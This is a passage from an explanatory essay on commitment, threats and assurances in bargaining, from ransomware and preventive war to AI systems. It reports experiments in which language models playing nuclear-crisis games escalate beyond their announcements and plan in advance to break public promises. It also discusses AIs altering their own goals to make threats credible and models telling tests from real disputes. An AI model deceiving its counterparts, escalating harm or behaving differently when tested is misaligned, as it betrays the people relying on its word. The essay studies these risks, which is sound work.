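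Commitment seems to explain little of the decline in payments. Many victims refuse because they can restore their files from good backups, so refusing does them less harm than it used to. LeMagIT adds that organisations have learned that paying a gang to delete stolen data does not release them from their legal duty to report the theft and hardly reduces the risk of lawsuits. Some gangs also demand more money after being paid, which makes paying less attractive even to victims who have not committed to refusing.

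The differences between gangs support this explanation. DCOD reports that nearly 19% of the victims of Akira, a gang that locks entire computer systems at medium-sized companies, disclosed a payment, while none of Qilin's victims did. Similarly, 15% of Coveware's clients paid in the second quarter of 2026 when the attackers had stolen data without locking it, compared with 19% overall. Victims who were bound to refuse would do so whatever the attackers had done, but these victims seem to weigh the costs.

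The rise in attacks also doesn't show that refusals made gangs more aggressive. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026) gives three other explanations from the company Nord Security: police operations had kept the number of attacks down in 2025, two leading gangs are now competing for dominance, and stealing data is faster than locking it. Comparitech's figures have also led to suggestions that artificial intelligence is helping attackers work on a larger scale.

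A ban on payments is closer to the kind of commitment in the model. According to DCOD, North Carolina forbids its public bodies from paying ransoms, and the British government has proposed a similar rule. DCOD says such bans have led more organisations to refuse openly, but it does not separate the effect of the bans from that of better backups.

A ban on ransom payments by public bodies might protect them but shift attacks to private companies, because gangs would know which targets are forbidden to pay. It will do less if victims can pay in secret. Jenkins notes that Italy and Colombia outlawed ransom payments to kidnappers for a time with little apparent effect, and warns that such laws may only make negotiations secret. A fair test would compare attacks on public bodies before and after a ban with attacks on similar bodies elsewhere that can still pay. It should also count attacks on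 nearby private companies, since gangs may simply have switched to them.

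## Which commitments reduce the losses from conflict?

A ban on ransom payments is meant to stop threats by binding their targets. Many other conflicts, including some wars, happen because a party that would gladly bind itself to keep the peace has no way to do so. The case for greater commitment ability is strongest for these conflicts.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when war brings losses to both sides. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, the first has a 70% chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting. The first state expects 60 from a war and the second expects 20, so any agreement that gives the first between 60 and 80 leaves both better off than war. The width of that range, 20, equals their combined losses from fighting.

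Fearon gives two main reasons why sensible leaders might still fight. One is private information, as in Baliga and Sjöström's example of the risky ultimatum. The other is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some settlement to war, but at least one would later have a reason to break it and no higher authority can enforce it. Fearon also considers prizes that nobody can divide, but finds this explanation less convincing because states can usually add side payments or link one dispute to another.

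### A rising power that cannot promise restraint

To see how a commitment problem leads to war, suppose the territory yields 100 a year for two years, and a war this year would decide who holds it in both years. The first state is in decline and would win a war 70% of the time this year but only 10% next year. War still reduces each side's payoff by 10.

If the two states fight now, the declining state expects 130 and the rising state expects 50. To avoid war, the rising state could hand over all of this year's 100. But next year it would rather fight than give up more than 20, because it would then be so likely to win. The declining state can therefore expect at most 120 from peace, so it attacks.

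Both sides know all this and can see a better bargain. If the rising state gave up 100 this year and 40 next year, the declining state would get 140 and the rising state 60, 10 more for each than they expect from war. The bargain fails only because the rising state will have no reason to hand over the 40 once it is strong. Fearon argues that this inability to commit, rather than the shift in power itself, causes preventive war.

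Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in two other situations. In one, whoever strikes first gains an advantage, so neither side can safely trust the other to wait. In the other, the states bargain over something that affects their future strength, such as Czechoslovakia at Munich in 1938, so a concession makes the next demand harder to resist.

Even a partly reliable promise can prevent the war in the example. A promise of 40 next year is enough if it holds more than 75% of the time, and a promise of the full 100 is enough if it holds more than 30% of the time. If the promise then fails, the declining state loses, but by then it is too weak to gain anything by fighting. In this example, making the promise more reliable can prevent a war and never causes one, whereas the extortionist's threat at first led to more fires as it became more reliable.

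Weak commitment causes losses even without war. Leskelä points to the resources states spend on arms races and on watching one another, and to the trade they forgo because they can't trust each other. Fearon notes that if states could bind themselves to use their weapons only in defence, one state's efforts to protect itself would not have to make its neighbours less safe.

### Promising restraint with powerful AI

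Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this reasoning to advanced AI. The United States might be well ahead of its rivals in developing AI systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks. Patell and Guest doubt that this would necessarily give it an overwhelming military advantage, but a rival that expected such an advantage might attack first. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it could.

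In their model, the rival doesn't know whether the American government is restrained or aggressive. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 50 by overpowering the rival, and a preventive war would cost each side 10. If breaking a public promise of restraint would cost the aggressive government 20, it would still gain 30 overall. The promise reassures the rival only if breaking it would cost at least 50. Ordinary audience costs may be far lower, because American voters might not mind their leaders breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country that had outgrown all others might care little about its reputation abroad.

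An expensive gesture doesn't show that a government is restrained either. A restrained government would pay up to 10 to avoid the preventive war. An aggressive one would pay up to 60, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to gain 50 later, so it would imitate any gesture a restrained government was willing to make. In Fearon's 1997 model of threats, by contrast, a large enough sunk cost could show that a defender was ready to fight.

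Governments also change. A president who sincerely promises restraint may have a successor who does not share it, or may think differently once total dominance is within reach. Patell and Guest therefore look for arrangements that would still restrain a government whose aims had changed:

- The United States could keep a large number of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, that country could seize or destroy them.
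- It could build weapons that fire only in response to an attack. Rivals would need to know that it had no other weapons capable of a first strike, and neither side could be able to fool the sensors.
- It could install a mechanism that locks or destroys important assets, such as military data centres, if it struck first. A false alarm could then be disastrous.

Patell and Guest describe these ideas as speculative and far outside normal national security policy. The United States might use its new power to recover whatever it had pledged. A pledge that seems enormous today might also be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer.

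But the promise may not have to be very reliable. Suppose the rival would lose 40 if the United States overpowered it and 10 in a preventive war. It would attack only if it thought the chance of being overpowered was above 25%. Suppose it believes there is a 60% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the United States would get it first, and an 80% chance that the United States would then use it. The overall risk is about 34%, so the rival attacks. Measures that reduced the 80% to 50% would lower the overall risk to 21%, and the rival would not attack.

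Patell and Guest also warn that the ability to make such commitments could work against the United States. If it could bind itself to respect other countries' sovereignty, adversaries could pressure it to bind itself to less reasonable demands.

### Better promises can help extortionists

An extortionist also has to promise restraint to those who comply. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue that coercion depends as much on this assurance as on the threat. A more powerful state can threaten more credibly, but its target also has more reason to fear that it will make further demands. So a powerful state that wants others to comply needs a reputation for leaving them alone once they have.

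In the shopkeeper example, everyone could trust the threatener to spare a shop whose owner conceded. Suppose instead that he relies on an accomplice who sometimes sets the fire even after a concession. As before, the threat binds half the time, and a fire costs the shopkeeper 10 and the threatener 4. The threatener gains 4 from a concession, and making the threat costs him 0.16.

| Chance of a fire after conceding | Shopkeepers who would concede | Threats that would end in a fire | Threatener's average gain |
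|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 41% | −0.60 |
| 10% | 40% | 34% | 0.08 |
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 0.84 |

When the accomplice ignores 20% of concessions, the threatener would lose by making threats, so he makes none and there are no fires. If he finds an accomplice who ignores only 10%, extortion becomes profitable and a third of his threats end in a fire. The violence starts because his promise to honor concessions is more credible, even though his threat is no more credible than before. Further improvements to the promise would then reduce the number of fires per threat.

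If a ransomware gang could guarantee recovery, each victim that paid would be safer, but gangs would have more reason to attack. Suppose a gang demands $500,000 to unlock a company's files, but its software restores them only 60% of the time. The company will pay only if the files are worth more than about $833,000 to it. If a trusted intermediary held the ransom until the files were working again, any company whose files were worth more than $500,000 would pay.

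Cebul and colleagues tested their theory with a nationally representative survey of Americans, who read about a hypothetical dispute with China. The description of China's power and past restraint varied among respondents. Respondents were more willing to accept China's demands when both its threats and its assurances were credible. Greater Chinese power made the threats more believable and the assurances less so, while a record of restraint made the assurances more believable. The respondents were ordinary citizens judging a written scenario, so the experiment doesn't show how governments decide.

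Some historical cases fit the theory. Cebul and colleagues cite the view that Saddam Hussein had little reason to comply with American demands in 2002 and 2003 if he expected the United States to overthrow him anyway. Libya's ruler, Muammar al-Gadhafi, agreed in 2003 to give up his nuclear programme. Before dismantling it, he repeatedly sought and received assurances that the United States would not press for regime change. The United States intervened against him in 2011, which probably made its later assurances harder to believe.

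Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, reports that strong states succeed at coercion only about a third of the time, and blames many of the failures on targets' fear that they will be punished even if they comply. Political scientist Todd Sechser's explanation is that weak states resist to look tough and discourage future demands. Cebul and colleagues think a simpler explanation is enough: the target expects intolerable demands whatever it does, so it gains nothing by giving in. If they are right, one coercer's reliable promise to stop could change the target's mind, but it might not if Sechser is right, because the target may also worry about other states' demands.

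More credible assurances would make some conflicts less destructive, because targets who now fight out of fear would comply. But such assurances could also make coercion worth attempting in more cases. Which effect is larger depends partly on what would happen without the assurances. In the model of *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, a threat can win a state a better deal even when neither side would otherwise fight, but an assurance is necessary only when there would otherwise be a war.

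### Enforcing promises but not threats

Courts enforce a trader's contract but not a kidnapper's pledge to kill his hostage. Leskelä suggests that a system for verifying commitments between AIs could similarly include rules against extortion. Most participants would have reason to accept such rules, since extortion tends to make them poorer as a group.

The kidnapper's promise to release the hostage is useful to him too. A court that enforced this promise would protect the family that paid but encourage future kidnappings. To discourage kidnappers, courts have to refuse to enforce the promise as well as the pledge to kill, which is one reason for them not to uphold agreements made under duress.

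Extending this rule to every agreement made under threat would be a mistake. In the two-year example, the rising state gives up 140 of the 200 because the declining state would otherwise attack. An international court that refused to uphold coerced bargains would have to reject this one, and the two states would go to war.

The declining state would gain by attacking, whereas the kidnapper gains only if somebody pays him. Refusing to enforce the kidnapper's bargain therefore gives him a reason not to seize a hostage, but refusing to enforce the treaty removes the only alternative to a war that one side already prefers. An enforcer would need to tell these cases apart, and each party would have a reason to misrepresent which one it was in. An extortionist, for example, would want the court to believe that he would burn the shop even if he had no chance of being paid.

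### Who wants to check a commitment?

Even without selective enforcement, promises may have an advantage over threats because they are easier to verify. Leskelä argues that showing somebody your true intentions often takes effort from them too. They might have to examine your past behaviour, inspect how you make decisions or pay an expert to do so. A trading partner has good reason to make this effort, but the target of a threat does not.

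The worked example supports this. A shopkeeper loses 0.95 on average to a threat that she knows has a 10% chance of binding, and 3.75 to one that she knows has a 50% chance. It would therefore be against her interest to help the threatener prove that his commitment is the stronger kind.

The target's position changes if the threatener has already bound himself. Suppose she would lose 3 by conceding and 10 if he carried out the threat. His commitment will hold 80% of the time, but she believes the figure is 10%. She refuses because she expects to lose only 1, but her true expected loss is 8. If she had checked, she could have conceded and lost only 3. Leskelä accepts that somebody could commit to a threat whether or not the target was listening, but considers this unwise. It is unwise only if the threatener can rely on targets not to look, and a target who suspects that he is already bound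 may lose too much by not looking.

Leskelä also makes an exception for simple automatic devices. Anyone can understand a bomb wired to a door without help from the person who put it there. Such devices suit threats of destruction, but they are too crude to carry out most trade agreements, which must cover many possible circumstances. This suggests that better ways of examining one another's intentions should mainly help people who want to cooperate, while cheaper and more reliable automatic weapons should mainly help people who want to threaten.

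### Making failure less destructive

Another approach is to reduce the damage when bargaining fails. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how parties bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer formally introduced the idea in 2022, and a 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk argues for using it to prevent conflict between AI systems.

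Each party keeps making the same demands as before, so they don't need to agree on what would be fair. They also don't cancel commitments that clash, as Schelling's letter writers might have done. The Center points out that if one party's commitment lapses whenever the demands are incompatible, the other can exploit this by demanding more.

One kind of safe Pareto improvement uses a *surrogate goal*: a potential target arranges to respond to threats against something unimportant exactly as it would to threats against what it really values. The Effective Altruism Foundation traces the idea to proposals by Tobias Baumann in 2017 and 2018.

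For example, a shopkeeper might let a manager decide how to respond to any extortion. The manager must treat a threat to burn a certain scarecrow just like a threat to burn the shop, paying equally often in both cases. In Clifton's threat game, a payment moves 5 from the target to the threatener, and if there is a fire, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Suppose that if the scarecrow burns, the shopkeeper loses nothing and the threatener loses 1.9, and that the threatener always carries out a threat if the manager refuses to pay.

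| Threats refused | Threatener's gain: shop | Threatener's gain: scarecrow | Shopkeeper's loss: shop | Shopkeeper's loss: scarecrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.60 | 3.62 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.55 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

The threatener prefers to threaten the scarecrow because it works equally well and is slightly cheaper. The shopkeeper still pays as often as before, but she no longer loses the shop when the manager refuses. The improvement is "safe" because she and the threatener are both better off however often the manager refuses, provided he sometimes does. An AI system could go further and build a successor that actually disliked the surrogate harm, although the Center notes that committing to the right pattern of concessions would be enough.

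In *simulated conflict*, the parties bargain as usual but agree beforehand to accept the result of a simulated war if they fail to reach a deal. For example, two states might each demand 60 of a territory worth 100. Each would have a 50% chance of winning a real war but would lose 40 by fighting it, so each expects only 10 from war. If they instead run a simulation that gives each the same chance of winning the territory, each expects 50. If their demands had been compatible, they would have settled on the same terms with or without this agreement.

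The Center mentions single combat as a historical precedent, though an imperfect one. The substitute can be violent and still be an improvement. In one of the Center's examples, two AI systems make incompatible demands, and one has threatened to set off a doomsday device. They could agree that if talks fail, each will try to seize control without using such devices. The resulting fight would do less damage.

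### Why safe improvements might not be used

A change that reduces the losses from conflict can also make people less careful to avoid it. Suppose one of the two states is deciding whether to demand 50 or 60. It thinks there is a 70% chance that its rival will settle for 40 and a 30% chance that the rival will insist on 50. A demand for 50 is sure to succeed. A demand for 60 has a 30% chance of leading to war and is worth only 45 on average, so the state demands 50 and there is no war.

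Now suppose the state has offered to settle any conflict by simulation but doesn't know whether its rival will take part. If it thinks there is a 50% chance, a demand for 60 is worth 51 on average, so it asks for 60. If it is right about that chance, 15% of its negotiations will now end in a real war, up from none. The prospect of an agreement does harm here only because it changes the state's demands.

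Anyone who foresees this may refuse to take part, so the parties need a way to show that their demands have not risen. The Center considers two possible conditions. The weaker one is that a party demands the same amount whether or not the other side takes part. The state in the example meets this condition, since it demands 60 from everyone. The stricter one is that a party demands only what it would have demanded had it known the other side would not take part, which is 50 in the example. The stricter condition would prevent the extra wars, but researchers have not settled whether others could be persuaded to take part without it.

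The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. For example, each of two states might propose a simulation that gives it a 60% chance of winning. Both would much prefer either simulation to a real war, but if each insists on its own, they will still go to war.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offered a partial solution in 2024. They showed that, under certain assumptions, each party will choose to join an arrangement that leaves nobody worse off than if they had fully conceded to the other's demand. If both states demand 60, the arrangement would guarantee each at least 40 instead of 10. Each party accepts only fallback outcomes that leave the other side no better off than conceding, so neither gains by provoking a conflict. But the result assumes that the parties commit independently and can check how each other's commitments would have responded in other circumstances. It also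 assumes that they don't expect joining to make outsiders bargain harder with them. The Center adds that one of the proposed procedures needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

These agreements must also be credible. Once the threatener has threatened the scarecrow, the shopkeeper would rather lose it than pay 5. If he suspects that she will overrule her manager, and that only 70% of threats against the scarecrow will succeed compared with 80% of threats against the shop, he will go back to threatening the shop. Even if burning the scarecrow cost him nothing, he would gain only 3.50 on average by threatening it, compared with 3.60 for the shop.

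Simulated war has a similar weakness. The loser gets nothing under the agreement but could still expect 10 from a real war, so it will honor the agreement only if it would lose more than 10 by breaking it. The result would be easier to accept if the simulation accurately showed which side would have won a real war, but the states would have to reveal their military secrets to build such a simulation. Safe Pareto improvements could therefore greatly reduce the harm that commitments cause, but the parties can use them only if they already have considerable ability to commit.

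It is also unclear why a party should compare such an agreement only with its original strategy. The scarecrow reduces the shopkeeper's loss per threat from 6 to 4, but she would lose nothing if she could visibly commit to refusing and the threatener then left her alone. Oesterheld has described this as a gap in the justification for safe Pareto improvements, since a change that beats one way of bargaining may still be worse than another.

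The Center thinks surrogate goals may work only if a party adopts them before it makes other bargaining commitments, which is a problem if everyone is racing to commit first. An early decision could also rule them out by accident. For instance, developers might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, which would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when it could not reach anyone. The Center suggests making an exception for such emergencies.

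## How might AI systems change the ability to commit?

Surrogate goals and simulated wars work only between parties that can bind themselves and prove it. This is hard for people because nobody can inspect another person's intentions or copy a negotiator to see how she would behave. Developers can copy software, run it under test conditions and give it fixed instructions, so AI systems might eventually commit far more reliably than people or states.

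Leskelä surveys the ways AI systems might make credible commitments and finds serious drawbacks in all of them. An ideal method would support many kinds of commitment, work for whatever type of AI people end up building, and cost less than the resulting agreements are worth.

### Letting others inspect the code

In Tennenholtz's work on program equilibrium, each player's program reads the other's before acting. Early writers on AI safety often assumed that advanced AI systems could read each other in a similar way, because they expected these systems to have elegant designs and explicitly written goals. Two such systems could make detailed conditional commitments, or even merge their goals to form a lasting alliance.

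Today's leading systems are neural networks, which consist of huge numbers of values adjusted during training. Reading those values reveals little about what a system will do. Leskelä notes that the nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, yet researchers who know how the neurons connect still can't explain most of what the neurons do. One reader of *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* replied that researchers have the worm's wiring but not the strength of its connections. An AI system that received another's complete network would have both, so understanding that network may be easier than the comparison with the worm suggests.

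Another reader suggested testing a copy of a system without trying to understand it. Two systems could exchange code, and each could run the other in invented situations, including some where it could betray its partner. A copy that would break its word 1% of the time has only about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests, so a perfect record would be good evidence of reliability in similar situations. It would be much weaker evidence of how the system would behave in a rare dispute with enormous stakes, especially if the copy could tell a test from a real dispute.

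Inspection also has to cover everything that matters. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that someone may modify the code after the inspection. Leskelä adds that a system could secretly change the outside world before making itself transparent. For example, an extortionist's AI might hire an arsonist to burn down a shop before an inspection shows that the AI honestly intends to spare it. Revealing code or strategies may also be impractical, according to *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), and different systems may implement their commitments in incompatible ways.

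### Successors and delegates

An AI system that cannot make its own intentions clear might build another system whose intentions are clear. Clifton describes two systems that agree on a treaty and build a successor whose goal is to carry it out. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions a more modest version, in which a system delegates to a subagent bound by instructions that others can audit.

A system might also change its own goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an advanced AI could have reason to do this in order to bargain, make threats and resist blackmail more effectively. In the shop example, the threatener loses 4 by burning a shop. If he could make himself value punishing a refusal at 5, he would gain 1 by burning it, and his threat would be credible without any other support. However,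 the change would affect what others did only if they could observe it.

Companies already use delegation in a similar way. A manager whose job is to keep a company in a market regardless of profit will respond differently to a rival's threats than the owners would. But Leskelä warns that an AI delegate may be just as hard to understand as the system it acts for. A party could train a delegate for a single negotiation while the other side watched, though enforcing the agreement afterwards would probably require a more capable system.

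Delegates can also lock both sides into a clash. In one of the Center's examples, two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60% of a disputed resource before either has verified what the other has done. If each does this at a random moment within 100 hours and verification takes 10 hours, there is a 19% chance that both will commit before seeing the other's commitment. Cutting verification to one hour reduces this chance to about 2%. But if the systems also choose a random moment within the first 10 hours, it returns to 19%.

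### Trusted verifiers

Leskelä considers whether a group of AI systems could jointly build an arbitrator with far more computing power than any of them. The arbitrator would judge whether each party meant to honour its commitments, but it would not need to punish anyone. The builders could watch one another to ensure that nobody secretly biased it.

Such an arbitrator might have to grow as the systems it judged became more capable, and it could come to require more resources than the agreements were worth. That burden might still be bearable if the parties needed the arbitrator only for an unstable early period, by the end of which they would have made most of the valuable agreements.

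A verifier might also exploit what it learns. *Conditional Recall* cites the economists Akbarpour and Li, who showed that many standard auction designs become unworkable when the auctioneer can profit from private information, unless something binds the auctioneer too. An arbitrator that knew every party's real intentions could do much more damage.

Relying on existing trust takes fewer resources. If system A trusts B because they share components, and B trusts C because they have worked together, B can vouch for A and C to each other. Longer chains are less dependable. If each link is 95% reliable and links fail independently, a chain of five links is 77% reliable.

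### Automatic retaliation

A simple device that reacts to sensors avoids the problem of understanding another mind. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes the best-known example, the Soviet system Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once activated, it monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it detected them and could not contact the leadership, it gave an officer in a protected bunker the authority to launch.

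A person therefore still made the final decision. A fully automatic system would remove that person and the chance that he would refuse or recognise a mistake. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not report it to his superiors.

Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed 800 British citizens in September 2023 to find out whether automation makes a threat more convincing. Respondents imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. Some read that President Putin would make the final decision, and others read that a computer would launch automatically. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the order.

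Respondents who read about the automatic system thought Russia was, on average, 12.3 percentage points more likely to carry out its threat than other respondents did. About 20% of them strongly opposed crossing Russia's red line, compared with 11% of the others. But more than 40% of each group supported crossing it.

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) also report a second survey, of about 1,060 citizens, which used less dramatic wording, and a third, of 117 Members of Parliament, who each judged both versions of the threat. The politicians were nine percentage points more likely to support backing down when the threat was automatic, a difference of only about ten people. On average, they did not find the automatic threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates and wanted to avoid a disaster.

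These effects are modest compared with what automation could do to the binding probability. Suppose a country's targets refuse 60% of its nuclear threats, and its leader carries out 10% of those they refuse. Nuclear use then follows 6% of threats. If automation reduced refusals by nine points, to 51%, but raised the chance of follow-through to 90%, nuclear use would follow 46% of threats. Refusals would have to fall below 7% to bring nuclear use back to 6% of threats.

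The surveys described a hypothetical crisis, so they do not show how a government would respond to a real one. They also stated that intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat, which removed an important source of doubt. Schwartz and Horowitz expect verification to be extremely difficult in practice. A state would be unlikely to share the system's source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. The state would also have reason to claim automation it did not have.

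### Would more capable systems avoid conflict?

Researchers who study cooperation between AI systems weigh the benefits and dangers of commitment differently. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, stresses the cooperation that is lost when parties cannot commit. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, agrees that commitments can support treaties and trade, and suggests that AI agents could carry out agreements too complicated for an ordinary contract. But it calls the ability to commit "dual-use" and warns of extortion, brinkmanship and mistaken commitments. Hammond and colleagues also expect people to have incentives to build systems with this ability, so the ability may spread whether or not its overall effect is good.

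The Center on Long-Term Risk wants researchers to develop cooperative commitments before other kinds. This would be easier if the two kinds needed different technology. Leskelä argues that promises are easier to verify than threats, which gives some reason for hope. But a technique that can bind a successor to a treaty can probably also bind it to an unreasonable demand, as the Center's example of the disputed resource shows.

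A more optimistic view is that sufficiently capable systems would find ways to avoid conflict without any special effort by researchers. On this view, as Clifton explains it, advanced AI systems might be able to remove both of Fearon's main causes of war, private information and the inability to commit. If a state could prove that it had a 60% chance of winning a war, the two sides could commit to a 60–40 split and avoid the losses of a war.

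A state that proved its strength might expose a secret weapon. To avoid this, Clifton suggests that AI systems could make copies of themselves and let the copies inspect each other. The copies would report only what the two sides needed to reach an agreement. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) prove in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that, under certain assumptions, parties can reach an efficient outcome without a mediator if they can make both their commitments and their disclosures conditional. Like the folk theorem of Kalai and colleagues, this result shows that a good outcome is possible but doesn't show that the parties will settle on it.

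Clifton doubts that capability alone would be enough, partly because early systems might not have time to make themselves transparent. Suppose two systems would each lose 100 in a conflict, and that redesigning both would cut the probability of conflict from 20% to 5%, an average gain of 15 for each. But suppose also that if only one redesigned itself, it would fall behind and lose 25, its rival would gain 25, and the risk of conflict would stay the same. Each would then do better not to redesign itself, whatever the other did. A binding agreement to redesign together would solve this, but they cannot yet make one.

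The other main part of Clifton's reply is the conjecture that AI systems will be able to start destructive conflicts well before they can redesign themselves, build successors or examine a rival's workings. Clifton presents this order as a possibility and gives no evidence that it is likely. Leskelä describes a similar path, in which early systems surpass people in other ways but are poor at committing, and their successors become much better at it. Leskelä's path depends on current neural networks being hard to interpret, and nobody knows how long that will last. A commenter on Leskelä's essay thought that advanced systems might find it easier to examine one another than to hide their intentions.

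Even if Clifton is right about the order, early systems that were no better than people at committing would not cause the rise in carried-out threats seen in the worked example. That danger would come later, once commitments were reliable enough to make threats worthwhile but not to make nearly every target concede. The harm would depend on how long this stage lasted and how many disputes took place during it.

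Some obstacles could remain no matter how capable AI systems became. Finding out how willing a very complex system is to fight might require running expensive simulations of it, and others might still be unable to tell whether it had disclosed everything. Like Schelling's letter writers, systems would also sometimes have to commit without knowing what others had committed to.

Finally, an AI system might not be averse to conflict. Training that rewards systems for outperforming rivals could favour spite, because harming a rival improves a system's relative score. A system could also come to prefer endless punishment to any settlement other than its favourite. It would then behave as if it had made an extreme commitment, although it never chose to.

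### Language models in simulated crises

Experiments with existing AI systems have mostly studied announcements that nothing enforces. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

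On average, the models did what they had announced about 70% of the time. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels its actions went further than its announcements 70% of the time. Leskelä had warned that a good record is weak evidence when stakes rise, because even a party that plans to cheat later has reason to be honest at first. Claude's opponents had its record in memory but did not adapt to it.

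Threats rarely made an opponent retreat. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included alerts and threats as well as attacks. This fell to 18% when the action was the use of tactical nuclear weapons or something more severe. De-escalation meant only choosing a less aggressive action, and no model chose any of the eight available concessions.

The models often went beyond threats. Payne reports that players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini deliberately chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action, but the simulation escalated it to all-out war, because it occasionally replaced an action with a more extreme one to represent an accident. In those two cases, as with automatic retaliation, the harm was greater than the threatener had intended.

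Payne concludes that high credibility on both sides sometimes speeds up conflict. The main evidence comes from three games in which a model played against a copy of itself.

| Model playing itself | Credibility of both sides | First nuclear-level action | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

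This is too little evidence to isolate the effect of credibility. Each model played itself only once, and the scenarios differed. The two GPT-5.2 players were also highly credible, yet neither went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. The Gemini players were less credible but finished almost as quickly as the Claude players. What the models were credible about may matter more. Opponents learned to expect restraint from GPT-5.2 and exploited it in games without a deadline, where GPT-5.2 lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won six of eight.

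A model may also misunderstand what another model's announcement means. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models in six 10-round games. In each round, every model recorded a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. Models that broke their word had usually planned to do so before making the announcement, and this was true of over 90% of broken announcements in the games with the most deception. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break almost every announcement in another.

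Some AI models treated announcements as binding, while others treated them as cheap talk. The resulting payoff differences appeared in the first round and lasted through all 10, which suggests that the more trusting models did not learn to protect themselves. In the shopkeeper model, this corresponds to a lasting gap between a commitment's perceived and actual reliability.

Some tests in *GT-HarmBench* (2026) come closer to studying commitment devices. A language model is given some prompts in which the other party has only announced what it will do, and others in which that party has signed a legally binding agreement, with independent verification and damages for breaking it. Comparing the model's choices can show whether it gives a contract more weight than an announcement, but only the other party is bound in these prompts.

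*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) examines how AI agents respond to threats against a surrogate goal. It includes threats to do something pointless, such as spending money to print pictures of the Pope, to check that agents take surrogate threats seriously for strategic reasons. Under the test's instructions, text added to a scenario must not change how credible or severe the threat is.

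Researchers could test partial commitment by varying how credible the players' commitments are. Such a test needs many independent pairings, which language models could supply cheaply because each game can begin with no memory of the last. However, even thousands of games with one model might reveal little about how people or other models would behave.
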